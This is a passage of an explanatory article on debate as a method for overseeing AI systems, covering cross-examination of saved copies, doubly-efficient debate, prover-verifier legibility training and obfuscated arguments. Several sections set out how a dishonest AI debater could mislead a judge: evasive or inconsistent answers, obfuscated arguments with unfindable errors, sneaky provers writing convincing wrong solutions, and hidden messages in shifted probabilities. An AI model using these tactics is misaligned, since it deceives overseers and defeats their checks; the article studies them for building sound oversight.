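Barnes and colleagues' solution is cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater that the opponent can question later. The copy has no information about what has happened since, including which part of its argument is now under attack, so it can't interpret the statement to suit the current dispute.

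Under the 2019 rules, a debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument. It picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question of up to 200 characters. A copy of the debater that made the statement answers in up to 200 characters. The questioner can ask a moderate number of questions, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This happens outside the main debate, so it uses the judge's time only when a debater quotes an answer.

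Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this idea as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true. This is easy with a language model, because one can rerun the same model on the transcript as it stood when the model made the statement.

A reader of the OpenAI report compared this to a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other narrows it down with questions. The first player can cheat by repeatedly switching to a new word that fits every answer so far. If that player's teammate sees only the notes from the first few turns and has to name the word, cheating becomes much harder unless a word was already in the notes.

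In the iceberg example, the challenger asks the saved copy whether "displacement" meant the underwater volume of the ice and air together or of the ice alone.

If the copy usually answers "the ice alone", the challenger quotes that answer and attacks the conclusion. More ice is now below the waterline, but the tub overflows only if the total displacement rises.

If the copy's usual answer is "the ice and the air", the challenger attacks the premise, because the air escaped rather than sinking lower in the water. In the example above, the total stays at 900 litres.

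The copy may also refuse to answer, or reply that neither option is right. The challenger can rephrase the question to address the objection and, if that fails, quote the refusal as evidence of evasion. A proposer that won't say whether it accepts a statement also can't easily rely on it later, because the challenger can show the judge the earlier non-answer. Barnes and colleagues are least confident about this case. They suspect that if some dishonest strategy can defeat cross-examination, it will combine evasion and inconsistency.

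A copy that switches between the two meanings does no better. If it gives each answer half the time and the challenger asks ten times, all ten answers will agree with a probability of only 1 in 512, so the challenger will almost certainly have two contradictory answers to show the judge.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination also extends what ideal debaters can prove to a judge, from PSPACE to NEXP. A map illustrates how debaters can use a proof too long for anyone to write down.

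Suppose a short program describes a map with 2<sup>1000</sup> regions, and the proposer claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no two neighbouring regions match. In an ordinary debate, the challenger asks for the colour of one region and then for the colour of its neighbour. The proposer remembers its first answer and picks a different colour. If three colours are not enough, but only because of how a vast number of regions fit together, the proposer can keep making up consistent answers for the whole debate.

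In cross-examination, the challenger puts each question to a fresh copy of the proposer that hasn't heard the other questions. If the copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers define a complete colouring of the map, even though the proposer never wrote one out. If no valid colouring exists, this colouring must give two neighbouring regions the same colour. The challenger asks for the colours of those two regions, and the judge sees that they match.

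Barnes and colleagues make the same argument for the halving game. Suppose the dishonest proposer has a particular state in mind at the start for every moment in the computation, and a copy asked about any bit of that state gives the bit's value more than half the time. The challenger can then play as if the proposer had written out every state, repeatedly choosing a half that contains an error until a single step is in dispute.

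That step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the proposer states the bits its copies would give, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes a bit to make the step work, the challenger asks for that bit from a copy of the proposer from the start of the debate. Each answer has a better than even chance of contradicting the proposer, so the chance that ten questions all fail to produce a contradiction is less than one in a thousand.

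The same jump in complexity appears elsewhere. According to *Constraint Logic*, a paper on the complexity of games, two-player games of bounded length correspond to PSPACE, and team games with hidden information correspond to NEXP. A debater and its saved copies are in effect a team whose members have seen different parts of the game. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) likewise gives NEXP for a judge who questions two provers that cannot communicate.

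Like the PSPACE result, this result assumes optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 forum post that lists debate with cross-examination alongside other training proposals, explains that such results mean a person who knew the model was playing optimally could trust its answer, but might have no way to verify it. One reader objected that no physical machine can play optimally on problems this hard, so a safety argument based on optimal play gives no information about the systems people will actually train. Another replied that it still helps to know what would happen at the optimum, much as engineers put more trust in a learning algorithm that provably works with unlimited data.

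### What the debaters still need to know

Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination in effect makes debaters work out their whole case, and stand by it, before the dispute begins. This would greatly reduce how much a proposer must write. In the code example, the proposer could open with "this code works", and the challenger could ask a saved copy of the proposer about any of the 300 functions. The copy would have no allegation to tailor its defence to. The proposer would be committed to its answers about all 3,000 statements without having to write them out.

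But the commitment is weak if the copy's answers are inconsistent. If the proposer never considered what one of the functions does with an empty list, a copy asked about it has to work out the answer on the spot, in 200 characters, and may get a different result each time. This can happen to an honest proposer as easily as to a dishonest one.

Honest copies can also disagree when a question has several right answers. For example, a map that can be coloured with three colours has at least six valid colourings, because swapping the colours in one gives another. Separate copies have to choose the same colouring without conferring. They could all choose the one that comes first in some fixed order, but only if they can find it.

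The rule that lets a debater pick which answer to show seems risky. If an honest copy gives a stray answer 5% of the time, asking it ten questions will produce at least one stray answer about 40% of the time. The challenger can quote a stray answer and leave out the ones that agreed. Judges would need a way to tell noise from deceit, such as seeing all ten answers.

In the halving game, the challenger can't ask about every bit of every state, so it must predict how the copy would answer and work out from those answers where the error is. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. But debaters that share the same trained network may still come to know different things, because they may use their computation on different parts of the problem. And if an argument is too big for either debater to follow,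 which Barnes and colleagues were already worried about, giving every term a precise meaning won't show the challenger where the flaw is.

### Doubts about training

Barnes and colleagues think cross-examination rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they have no secret way to coordinate.

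In team rock-paper-scissors, if a team always plays rock, its opponents will learn to play paper, but if each player picks a move at random, teammates match only one time in three. Barnes and colleagues think the debate game, described formally, has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that neither side would want to change. Training might then push the debaters from one strategy to another without settling. They report no training runs, so this remains a suspicion.

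They are also concerned about the instruction to assume that one debater is perfectly honest. The assumption may be harmless once training has succeeded. Early in training, though, both debaters may mislead the judge, and a judge who reliably favours only perfect honesty gives neither a reason to become slightly more honest. A reader suggested that the more blatant liar would usually get caught first, which would push training towards honesty, but added that this depends on how much judges reward catching an opponent in an irrelevant slip.

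Cross-examination might also give a dishonest debater new ways to delay the debate or confuse it enough to force a draw.

### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team designed rules meant to create similar incentives. In one version, if a debater's answer to a cross-examination question surprises the opponent, the debate backtracks to the round the question was about. The debater confirms the answer, and the two replay the debate from there, with the opponent free to choose different moves. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both sides have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which is equivalent to having committed to those answers in advance. The procedure needs good faith, because a losing debater could backtrack forever.

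In another version, each side has two people. One debates while the other waits outside, and the debaters can write notes that the judge doesn't see. A debater who suspects that the opponent has tailored an answer to later events can challenge it. The opponent's partner then comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is correct, the challenger's side wins the debate. The two answers should be hard to tell apart if the original answer was consistent.

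The team had not tested this version, and readers soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a side that rates its chances with the judge below 50% should contest an answer at once, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One reader proposed using yes-or-no questions instead, with an outright win if the two partners disagree. But partners could agree always to say yes, or a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would probably differ.

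Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They don't report a measured success rate to compare with their 90% target.

### Experiments with language models

No published experiment appears to have tested debate in which one model questions saved copies of another, although saving a copy of a language model is easy. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, ends by proposing that researchers revisit this work with today's models. Its author, a former competitive debater, recommends the questioning periods of American policy debate, in which speakers answer questions for three minutes after each opening speech. Unlike saved copies, these speakers answer in person and know everything that has happened in the debate so far.

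A recent experiment with language models, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), has the same limitation. Human judges could ask either of two AI debaters for clarification during three rounds, but the debaters could see the whole exchange when they answered. The term "cross-examination" can also mislead, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for a technique in which the challenger names one location in a computation that the proposer has written out.

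Hammond and Adam-Day ran the closest test. They trained a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, to question one or two copies of a stronger model, GPT-4o, and then decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. When there were two copies, they could not communicate with each other, so the weaker model could compare their answers.

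Questioning two provers raised accuracy by about 11% over a weak model trained alone, about the same gain as questioning one prover. Two provers had an advantage on the hardest cases. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems that the weak model got wrong every time, and the version with two provers had the fewest. After they changed the training method, this measure improved for every protocol and ordinary debate did particularly well, so the advantage may depend on how the models are trained. On a simpler task, comparing networks of points, two provers brought no gain.

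The experiment leaves out much of what Barnes and colleagues proposed. Both provers have the same goal and no opponent. The weak judge has to come up with the questions itself, whereas in cross-examination a challenger as capable as the proposer would ask them.

Writing good questions is itself hard. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system that reads a model's explanation of an answer and writes yes-or-no follow-up questions, along with the replies a consistent model should give. In one example, a model chooses between a Jewish person donating items at a charity dinner and a Sikh person handing out flyers, and answers that the Sikh person is the one "giving". The system then asks whether donating items is giving. A consistent model would have to say no, because it chose the other person.

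Human raters checked follow-ups to 20 such explanations. With the best version of the system, 45% of the questions could expose a contradiction and came with the right expected reply. Another 30% of the time, the system produced no usable result. Asking a language model directly for questions did somewhat worse, with 38% fully successful. The models are older and the study didn't include a judged debate, but the task is close to what a challenger does when it predicts a copy's answers. Villa and colleagues also found that the best systems wrote better questions about explanations with more sentences, which gave them more statements to question, while the number of words made little difference.

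## What does it cost to write out the whole argument first?

If a proposer writes out its whole case first, it can't reinterpret the case later, and nobody has to question a saved copy of the proposer to find out what it meant. A reader of *Debate update* suggested this in 2020 as a possible remedy for a different problem. In that post, Barnes and Christiano had reported that dishonest debaters could build long arguments whose errors nobody could find. The reader suggested that each debater first write a detailed argument in language the judge understands. The two would then read each other's arguments and debate by quoting short passages. If one side quoted a passage and called it unsupported, the other would have to point to the sentences that support it.

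Barnes replied that the reader's proposal works only for arguments short enough to write down, though real debates would probably look much like it. An argument that takes 60 written subclaims in a recursive debate can take more than a million under the proposal. Debaters that run in polynomial time can write only arguments of polynomial length, so the method settles questions in MA, where a checker reads a written proof and may occasionally err. The original hope was that debate could settle all questions in PSPACE, including those whose full arguments are exponentially long.

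Barnes and Christiano had come to think this hope was too optimistic for any form of debate. They argue that if the honest debater has limited computation, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater's own computation could verify. They also expect this limit to matter in practice. There seem to be many more questions on which an expert can rightly be 90% confident than questions on which the expert can write a step-by-step argument that justifies this confidence to a layperson in a reasonable time. The expert may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

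Debate can still help once both sides have written everything down, because a challenger can tell people which line to check. Asking them to check every line would be very expensive. Barnes and Christiano point out that one could instead run a checker, a model trained to imitate a human judge, over both texts, but the checker might imitate people badly.

### One wrong line

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state and prove this as a theorem for their 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate. The name means that the honest debater and the judge must each use little computation.

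Both debaters and the judge start with the same program, which may be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some of its steps are questions to a person, and the debaters predict the person's answers. The proposer writes a transcript that gives the result of every step, ending with the program's answer. The challenger names one step it considers wrong and the earlier entries that step depends on. The judge reads only those entries and carries out the step, asking a person if the step calls for it. The proposer wins if its entry for that step is right.

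An honest proposer's transcript has no wrong entries, so the proposer wins whichever entry the challenger names. If the final answer is false, at least one entry does not follow from the earlier ones, even if the proposer has unlimited computation. The challenger can run the program itself, compare the two transcripts and name the first entry where they differ. The entries before it match, so that entry must be wrong.

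Suppose the program takes *T* steps and each question to a person is at most *l* bits long. The theorem for fixed human answers has three parts:

- The honest debater needs O(*T* log *T*) time, which means at most a fixed multiple of *T* log *T*. The factor of log *T* is bookkeeping, and the debater runs the program only once.
- The judge needs O(*l* log *T*) time.
- The judge puts at most one question to a person, however long the program runs.

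The honest side always wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the halving game, in which the proposer states midpoints instead of a full transcript. The honest debater's time is the same, but the judge's time is O(*S* log *T*), where *S* is the size of the program's memory, because the judge reads every midpoint. For a program of 1,048,576 steps, the approximate costs are:

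| | Full transcript | Halving, memory of 1,000 bits | Halving, memory of 1,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes | 1,000,000 bits | 20,000 bits | 20,000,000 bits |
| Judge reads, for an ordinary step | 100 bits | 20,000 bits | 20,000,000 bits |
| Honest proposer computes | The whole program | The whole program | The whole program |

Halving therefore saves writing only when the program's memory is small compared with its running time. If a program has to store most of its earlier results, as a long legal or scientific analysis might, it takes less writing to state it in full.

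The theorem also covers cases where the proposer has to find a solution as well as check it. The proposer first writes the solution, such as a plan with a justification for each step, and the shared program becomes a procedure for checking it. The honest debater's time limit applies only once it has the solution, so the theorem doesn't limit how long finding the solution takes.

### When people disagree

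Two careful readers may disagree about whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to handle human answers that vary, treating each answer as if it came from a person picked at random.

One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions exclude studies with clear flaws. For one study, the proposer states the probability that a person would see a clear flaw, say 3/4. The transcript can't continue without a definite answer, so the debaters draw yes or no at random, with a 3/4 chance of yes.

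Neither debater can be trusted to make the draw alone, so they make it together. Each gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of its opponent, which can't see the other number. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the transcript records a flaw. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is truly random, so a dishonest debater can't steer it.

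The challenger can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then asks many people whether they see a flaw. If the share who do is close enough to 3/4, the proposer wins. If the challenger never objects, the transcript's last entry decides the debate.

This version needs a stability condition, because small errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long transcript. A program is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most *δ* changes the probability that the program outputs "yes" by less than *Kδ*. Suppose a program surveys 1,000 people and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being flipped. If the program reports the average, the result will barely change, but if it reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, it will be wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that questions like the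 second are hardly worth asking, since a mistake about one person can reverse the result.

For a *K*-Lipschitz program, the honest debater provably needs O(*K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*) time and the judge needs O(*K*<sup>2</sup>) human answers, a number that depends on *T* only through *K*. The honest proposer of a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a proposer of a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. Debate reduces the judge's work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. In the worst case, *K* is about as large as *T*, so there is no reduction.

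Even then, the number of answers is huge. It is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the transcript. With the constants in the published proof, the judge collects 192*d*<sup>2</sup> ln 100 answers, where *d* = 150*K*. For *K* = 1, that is nearly 20 million people's answers to settle one disputed step, so the protocol needs fewer answers than asking every question directly only if the program contains more than about 20 million questions. The constants were presumably chosen to make the proof simple, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different ones in a version they checked with the proof software Lean. But the protocol has to detect very small errors in a probability, which always takes many answers.

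### What the judge saves and the proposer doesn't

Doubly-efficient debate reduces the number of human checks, but the proposer still has to write out all *T* steps of the argument. These steps are in a form that people can check, so there may be far more of them than the AI system needs.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about the protocol, addresses this gap by arguing that an AI system's reasoning can be broken into steps a person can judge. It relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can run any feasible computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so the human-checkable version should be at most polynomially longer. But it can still be too long to be practical. If a system solves a problem in 10,000 steps and the human-checkable version takes the square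 of that, the transcript has 100 million steps. In an extreme case, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and the human-checkable justification may be about as long as the data.

Returning to recursion would reduce what the proposer writes from 100 million steps to 20,000. The proposer writes the 10,000 steps that make sense to the AI systems, the challenger picks one, and the proposer expands only that step into 10,000 steps that humans can check. This requires the challenger to know which of the first 10,000 steps is wrong. With the full transcript, the challenger could find the error by doing the same work itself, but it may have no such method for steps that nobody has expanded.

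For the code change with 300 functions, the proposer writes all 3,000 statements before the challenger names one for the judge to check. Without a challenger, a reviewer would have to check all 3,000. Over 10,000 training examples, people make at most 10,000 checks instead of 30 million, while the proposer still writes 30 million statements.

The ten statements per function may not be enough, either. The dispute over the library call depended on a version number. A judge can't check "this call returns the right value" without knowing the version, so a full transcript must give it in advance. The transcript must also include the version for every other library call, and any other fact a judge might need to check a line. If each of the 3,000 statements needs 20 supporting facts, the opening grows by 60,000 statements, nearly all of which will go unread.

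Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are reliably wrong about some of the questions. The protocol also does not cover problems that have no transcript of feasible length that a person could check.

### Hints in a long transcript

A long transcript also gives the proposer many small choices. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine what a proposer can do with these choices while still winning honestly. In their example debate, the proposer correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance is the cause, although nobody asked about the cause.

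In the version of doubly-efficient debate where human answers vary, a proposer with a hidden yes-or-no message shifts every probability it states slightly up for "yes" or down for "no". If the shift is less than 1/(16*d*), with *d* again equal to 150*K*, an honest challenger has almost no grounds to object. The proposer's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the program would output "yes".

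The judge may never see the stated probabilities, but does see the answers drawn from them. A single answer reveals almost nothing. Over many steps, the shifts add up faster than the random variation, just as a coin's slight bias becomes obvious after enough tosses. Holland and colleagues prove that the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps, until the whole message has been revealed. The proof covers steps whose probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1.

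For *K* = 1, the largest shift this result permits is 1/2,400, and Δ<sup>2</sup>*T* reaches 1 after 5.76 million steps. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, but these figures suggest that the leak is slow and matters mainly for very long transcripts. The theorem also covers only what an observer could work out in principle. To read the message, a judge would need a good idea of what the answers would have been without the shift, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether such hints change anyone's mind.

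Holland and colleagues propose letting the challenger object to a pattern over the last *W* steps as well as to a single step. If the stated probabilities are biased in the same direction by at least 1/(*d*√*W*), the proposer's chance of winning falls to at most 1/150, while an unbiased proposer with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5. Catching a bias of 1/(16*d*) requires a window of at least 256 steps. The judge then has to check all of those steps instead of one, so the protocol saves less work. A proposer that shifted its probabilities up and down in a prearranged pattern would presumably escape detection, because the shifts would average out. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

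### Committing to answers without a challenger

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge relies on an honest challenger to find the wrong entry. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, keeps only the proposer and replaces the challenger with random checks. The proposer runs the whole of a fixed circuit that includes questions to a person, and records every question and answer. In the most efficient version for human judgment, the proposer sends the judge only a hash of this record, then uses a cryptographic proof to show that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.

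The answers might still be false, so the judge picks some at random, has the proposer reveal them, and asks a person the same questions. This works if the circuit is *ε*-robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a fraction *ε* of the answers are wrong. For the result to be false, more than that fraction must be false. If the judge checks 2/*ε* answers, the chance of missing every false answer is at most 1/*e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 14%, and repeating the process lowers it further. For a circuit that tolerates 1% wrong answers, the judge checks 200 answers each time, even if the circuit contains a billion.

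The code change is not robust in this sense, because one bad function can break it. If one of the 3,000 statements is false and the judge checks 200 at random, it will miss the false one 93% of the time. A challenger that knows which statement is false needs only one check. Legal drafting has the same weakness. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* cites Robert Moses, who drafted New York State laws and gave himself enormous power with a few key phrases that legislators overlooked.

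Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy might make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with scattered human mistakes, but not much against a proposer that concentrates its false answers on one question. If three people answer each of the 3,000 questions, the proposer needs to falsify only two of the 9,000 answers to change one majority answer, which is a smaller fraction than one in 3,000. Making such a task robust would take more elaborate redundancy, and they list a theory of when this is possible as an open problem.

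Fixing the circuit in advance also shifts some of the up-front work to the supervisor, who has to specify which questions will decide the matter and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues have no protocol for tasks where the judge lacks even a description of the computation. Much of the work people want to supervise is like this, since they may not know how to do it themselves. Doubly-efficient debate also needs a shared program, though the program can be as loose as "check each step of the plan".

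A later protocol, from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of the writing by having the proposer compute its long messages without sending them. The judge asks for one bit of a message at a time, and before each new question it restores the proposer to its state just after computing the message. Because of this reset, no answer can depend on the judge's other questions, so the proposer is as committed as if it had sent the whole text.

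This resembles questioning saved copies, except that Guan and colleagues' proposer has already done the whole computation and only looks up the answer. A language model would do the equivalent by writing a complete private argument that the judge samples but never reads in full. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on circuits built from a small digit classifier modelled on the judge in the 2018 pixel experiment. The judge needed a median of about 76 calls to the classifier, compared with up to 67 million to run a circuit directly. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. This few random checks can give that much certainty only if the circuit tolerates roughly 30% wrong answers, far more than a contract or a code change would tolerate. The judge also has to read the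 full circuit once in advance. After that, it ran faster than direct evaluation only for circuits with more than about seven million calls.

The proposer has to carry out the full computation in all of these protocols, but they differ in what it sends:

| Protocol | What the proposer sends | Human answers the judge needs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, fixed answers | The full transcript | At most 1 | An honest, capable challenger |
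| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, varying answers | The full transcript, with probabilities | A large multiple of *K*<sup>2</sup> | The same, and a stable program |
| *How to Avoid Debate*, hash version | A hash, a short proof and the sampled answers | About 2/*ε* | A robust circuit and secure cryptography |
| Guan and colleagues | Only the bits the judge asks for | A multiple of 1/*ε* | A robust circuit and a proposer that the judge can rewind |

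### Training models to write checkable answers

The theorems assume that a proposer can state its reasoning in a form the judge can check. Training a model to do this may make its answers less accurate.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models to produce reasoning that is clear and easy to check, which they call legibility. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier kept learning from the sneaky prover's new solutions.

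During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check solutions also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training used only the small verifier. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work, which suggests that the same process can teach a model to write convincing errors.

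The helpful prover ended up more accurate than it was at the start, but less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. It is separate from the problem of long opening statements, because the model's answers are worse even if nobody minds how much it writes. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, so using it on work that nobody can check would mean hoping that the habit of writing clearly carries over.

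*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. Developers first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. They then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The paper designs the training game so that, at equilibrium, the translator's output is both faithful to the solver's solution and checkable.

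The solver no longer has to compromise between finding an answer and explaining it. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator must keep it, and a good verifier should then reject the write-up. But the translator faces the same difficulty as the expert in Barnes and Christiano's account. If the solver reached its answer through patterns it learned from many examples, the shortest checkable argument may be far longer than the solution, or may rely on reasoning that the solver never used.

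## What if the challenger knows there is a flaw but cannot find it?

In a recursive debate, the challenger must choose a subclaim before the proposer has written out its support. If the challenger chooses a true subclaim, the dispute moves to a part of the argument that contains no error, and the proposer wins.

A dishonest proposer can exploit this by making an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains an error, but neither can feasibly find it. Cross-examining a saved copy of the proposer doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the error is either.

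Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020, after further debates between people. They noted that Irving and others had already warned that the best moves might be too hard for real debaters to find. They added that dishonest people could often create such situations in ordinary English, and that the result was hard to tell apart from honest debate. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still listed the problem as unsolved. Buhl and colleagues called it the main reason debate might not give the same verdict as checking the whole argument.

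### A number with unknown factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody had publicly identified as of early December 2026. That September, Scientific American described the largest RSA number factored up to then as tiny compared with those used in modern cryptography. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, reports that a later paper rumoured to break RSA encryption does not break it.

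Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above *X*.

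At least one of these statements is false. Taken literally, they make the challenger's first choice easy. One of the two primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it, so the second statement must be false if *X* is below the square root, and the first must be false if *X* is above it. But the proposer can avoid this by covering only the numbers up to the square root, which is enough to show that a number is prime. That range contains exactly one prime factor, and the challenger doesn't know which side of *X* it is on.

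If the proposer keeps halving the range, which starts with about 2<sup>1024</sup> numbers, the debate takes about 1,024 rounds to reach a single number. A challenger that always knew which half to attack would end up at the factor, and so could factor RSA-2048. One that guessed in every round would reach the factor about once in 2<sup>1024</sup> debates.

Other questions can cause the same problem. In their report on the 2019 project, Barnes and colleagues ask whether any string of bits has a certain property. The honest debater can prove that such a string exists but can't produce one. The dishonest debater claims that none exists and splits the possible strings into cases. The honest debater doesn't know which case to attack.

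Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring. If no one found a mistake in the proof, that would then be good evidence that it has none, even though failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists.

### Splitting on statements that nobody can settle

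The trick also works without prime numbers. Suppose the proposer has to defend a false claim *F*. It picks a statement *A* that both debaters consider 50% likely to be true, and offers two subclaims:

1. *A*
2. *A* ⇒ *F* ("if *A*, then *F*")

The two subclaims, *A* and "if *A*, then *F*", together imply *F*. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, the second subclaim is false if *A* is true, and the first is false if *A* is false. Exactly one subclaim is therefore wrong, and the challenger has an even chance of picking it.

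The proposer then defends each subclaim in the same way. To support *A*, it picks another 50% statement, *B*, and claims *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. To support *A* ⇒ *F*, it does the same with a statement *C*. There are now four leaf claims, and only one of them is false:

| Truth of the chosen statements | The false leaf claim |
|---|---|
| *A* is false, *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* is false, *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
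| *A* is true, *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

If the three statements are independent, each row has a 25% chance. After *k* levels, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> leaf claims, but still only one is false. At a depth of 10, a challenger choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

The proposer writes two subclaims per round and never needs to know where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this imbalance as the main difficulty, because the dishonest side can use a strategy that takes little computation but leaves the honest side with an intractable problem.

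The logical version is only a model of how an error can be hard to find. Its leaf claims are longer than the claims they support, and a judge couldn't check them without knowing whether *A*, *B* and *C* are true. In the RSA example, by contrast, the ranges shrink until the judge can check one by division.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to build such an argument in ordinary language. The proposer looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the proposer's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim should be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After many rounds, the proposer is either defending something true or has collected many false statements it is allowed to assume, which make it easy to argue for a false conclusion.

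### An error in both halves

In the prime-counting debate described earlier, the challenger could count the primes in each half of the range. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only over short ranges. For longer ranges, these debaters have estimates that are right on average but become less precise as the range grows. They also happen to know the exact count for a few long ranges.

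Suppose a long range consists of 1,024 blocks, each short enough to count, and both debaters know that the total is 50,000. The proposer claims 50,016. It estimates the two halves at 24,990 and 25,006, which add up to 20 less than its claim, so it adds 10 to each and states 25,000 and 25,016 as exact counts. On average, each count stated this way is 8 too high. The challenger has only the same rough estimates, so it can't show that either count is wrong. It picks a half, and the proposer repeats the procedure on that half.

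The average excess halves at each step, from 16 to 8 to 4, and is 1/64 when the debate reaches a single block. Counts are whole numbers, so if the estimates are accurate, about 16 of the 1,024 blocks are off by one and the rest are right. The judge counts only one block, and so finds an error in about one of every 64 debates.

The challenger is unlikely to choose the wrong half at the start, because both halves probably contain errors. But each choice excludes about half of the remaining errors. If there are 16 errors to begin with, about one is left after four rounds, and the challenger will probably miss it in the next six. Less accurate estimates would help the challenger because they would leave errors in more blocks.

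### What happened in the physics debates

Barnes and colleagues first ran into the problem in a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. Barnes played both sides. Without friction, the two streams had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Any good argument for the dishonest answer would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy.

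The dishonest side instead used Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. It argued that the pressure was higher in one of the pipes, so the water from that pipe should squirt farther. The argument had to be wrong somewhere, because Bernoulli's principle assumes that no energy is lost. Barnes, who was playing the honest side, was fairly sure there was a flaw but couldn't point to it.

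The perpetual motion argument is short, and a judge might well have preferred it. But Barnes and colleagues didn't want the judge to compare two whole arguments, because that seems unlikely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. They published examples about the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Nothing in the early splits showed which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without going through every statement.

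This evidence is quite limited. It comes from one small team, whose members both wrote the arguments and judged how hard the flaws were to find. They give no figures for how often judges accepted these arguments. Barnes told a reader that the team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. The team was less sure that obfuscation helped in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters already had many other tactics.

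Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and consider it likely in some settings. That fairly describes the Bernoulli debate, though the published arguments seem to be deliberate demonstrations. Barnes also pointed out that people may not be naturally good at obfuscation. If so, tests with people could understate what AI systems might do.

### Why a sound argument can look the same

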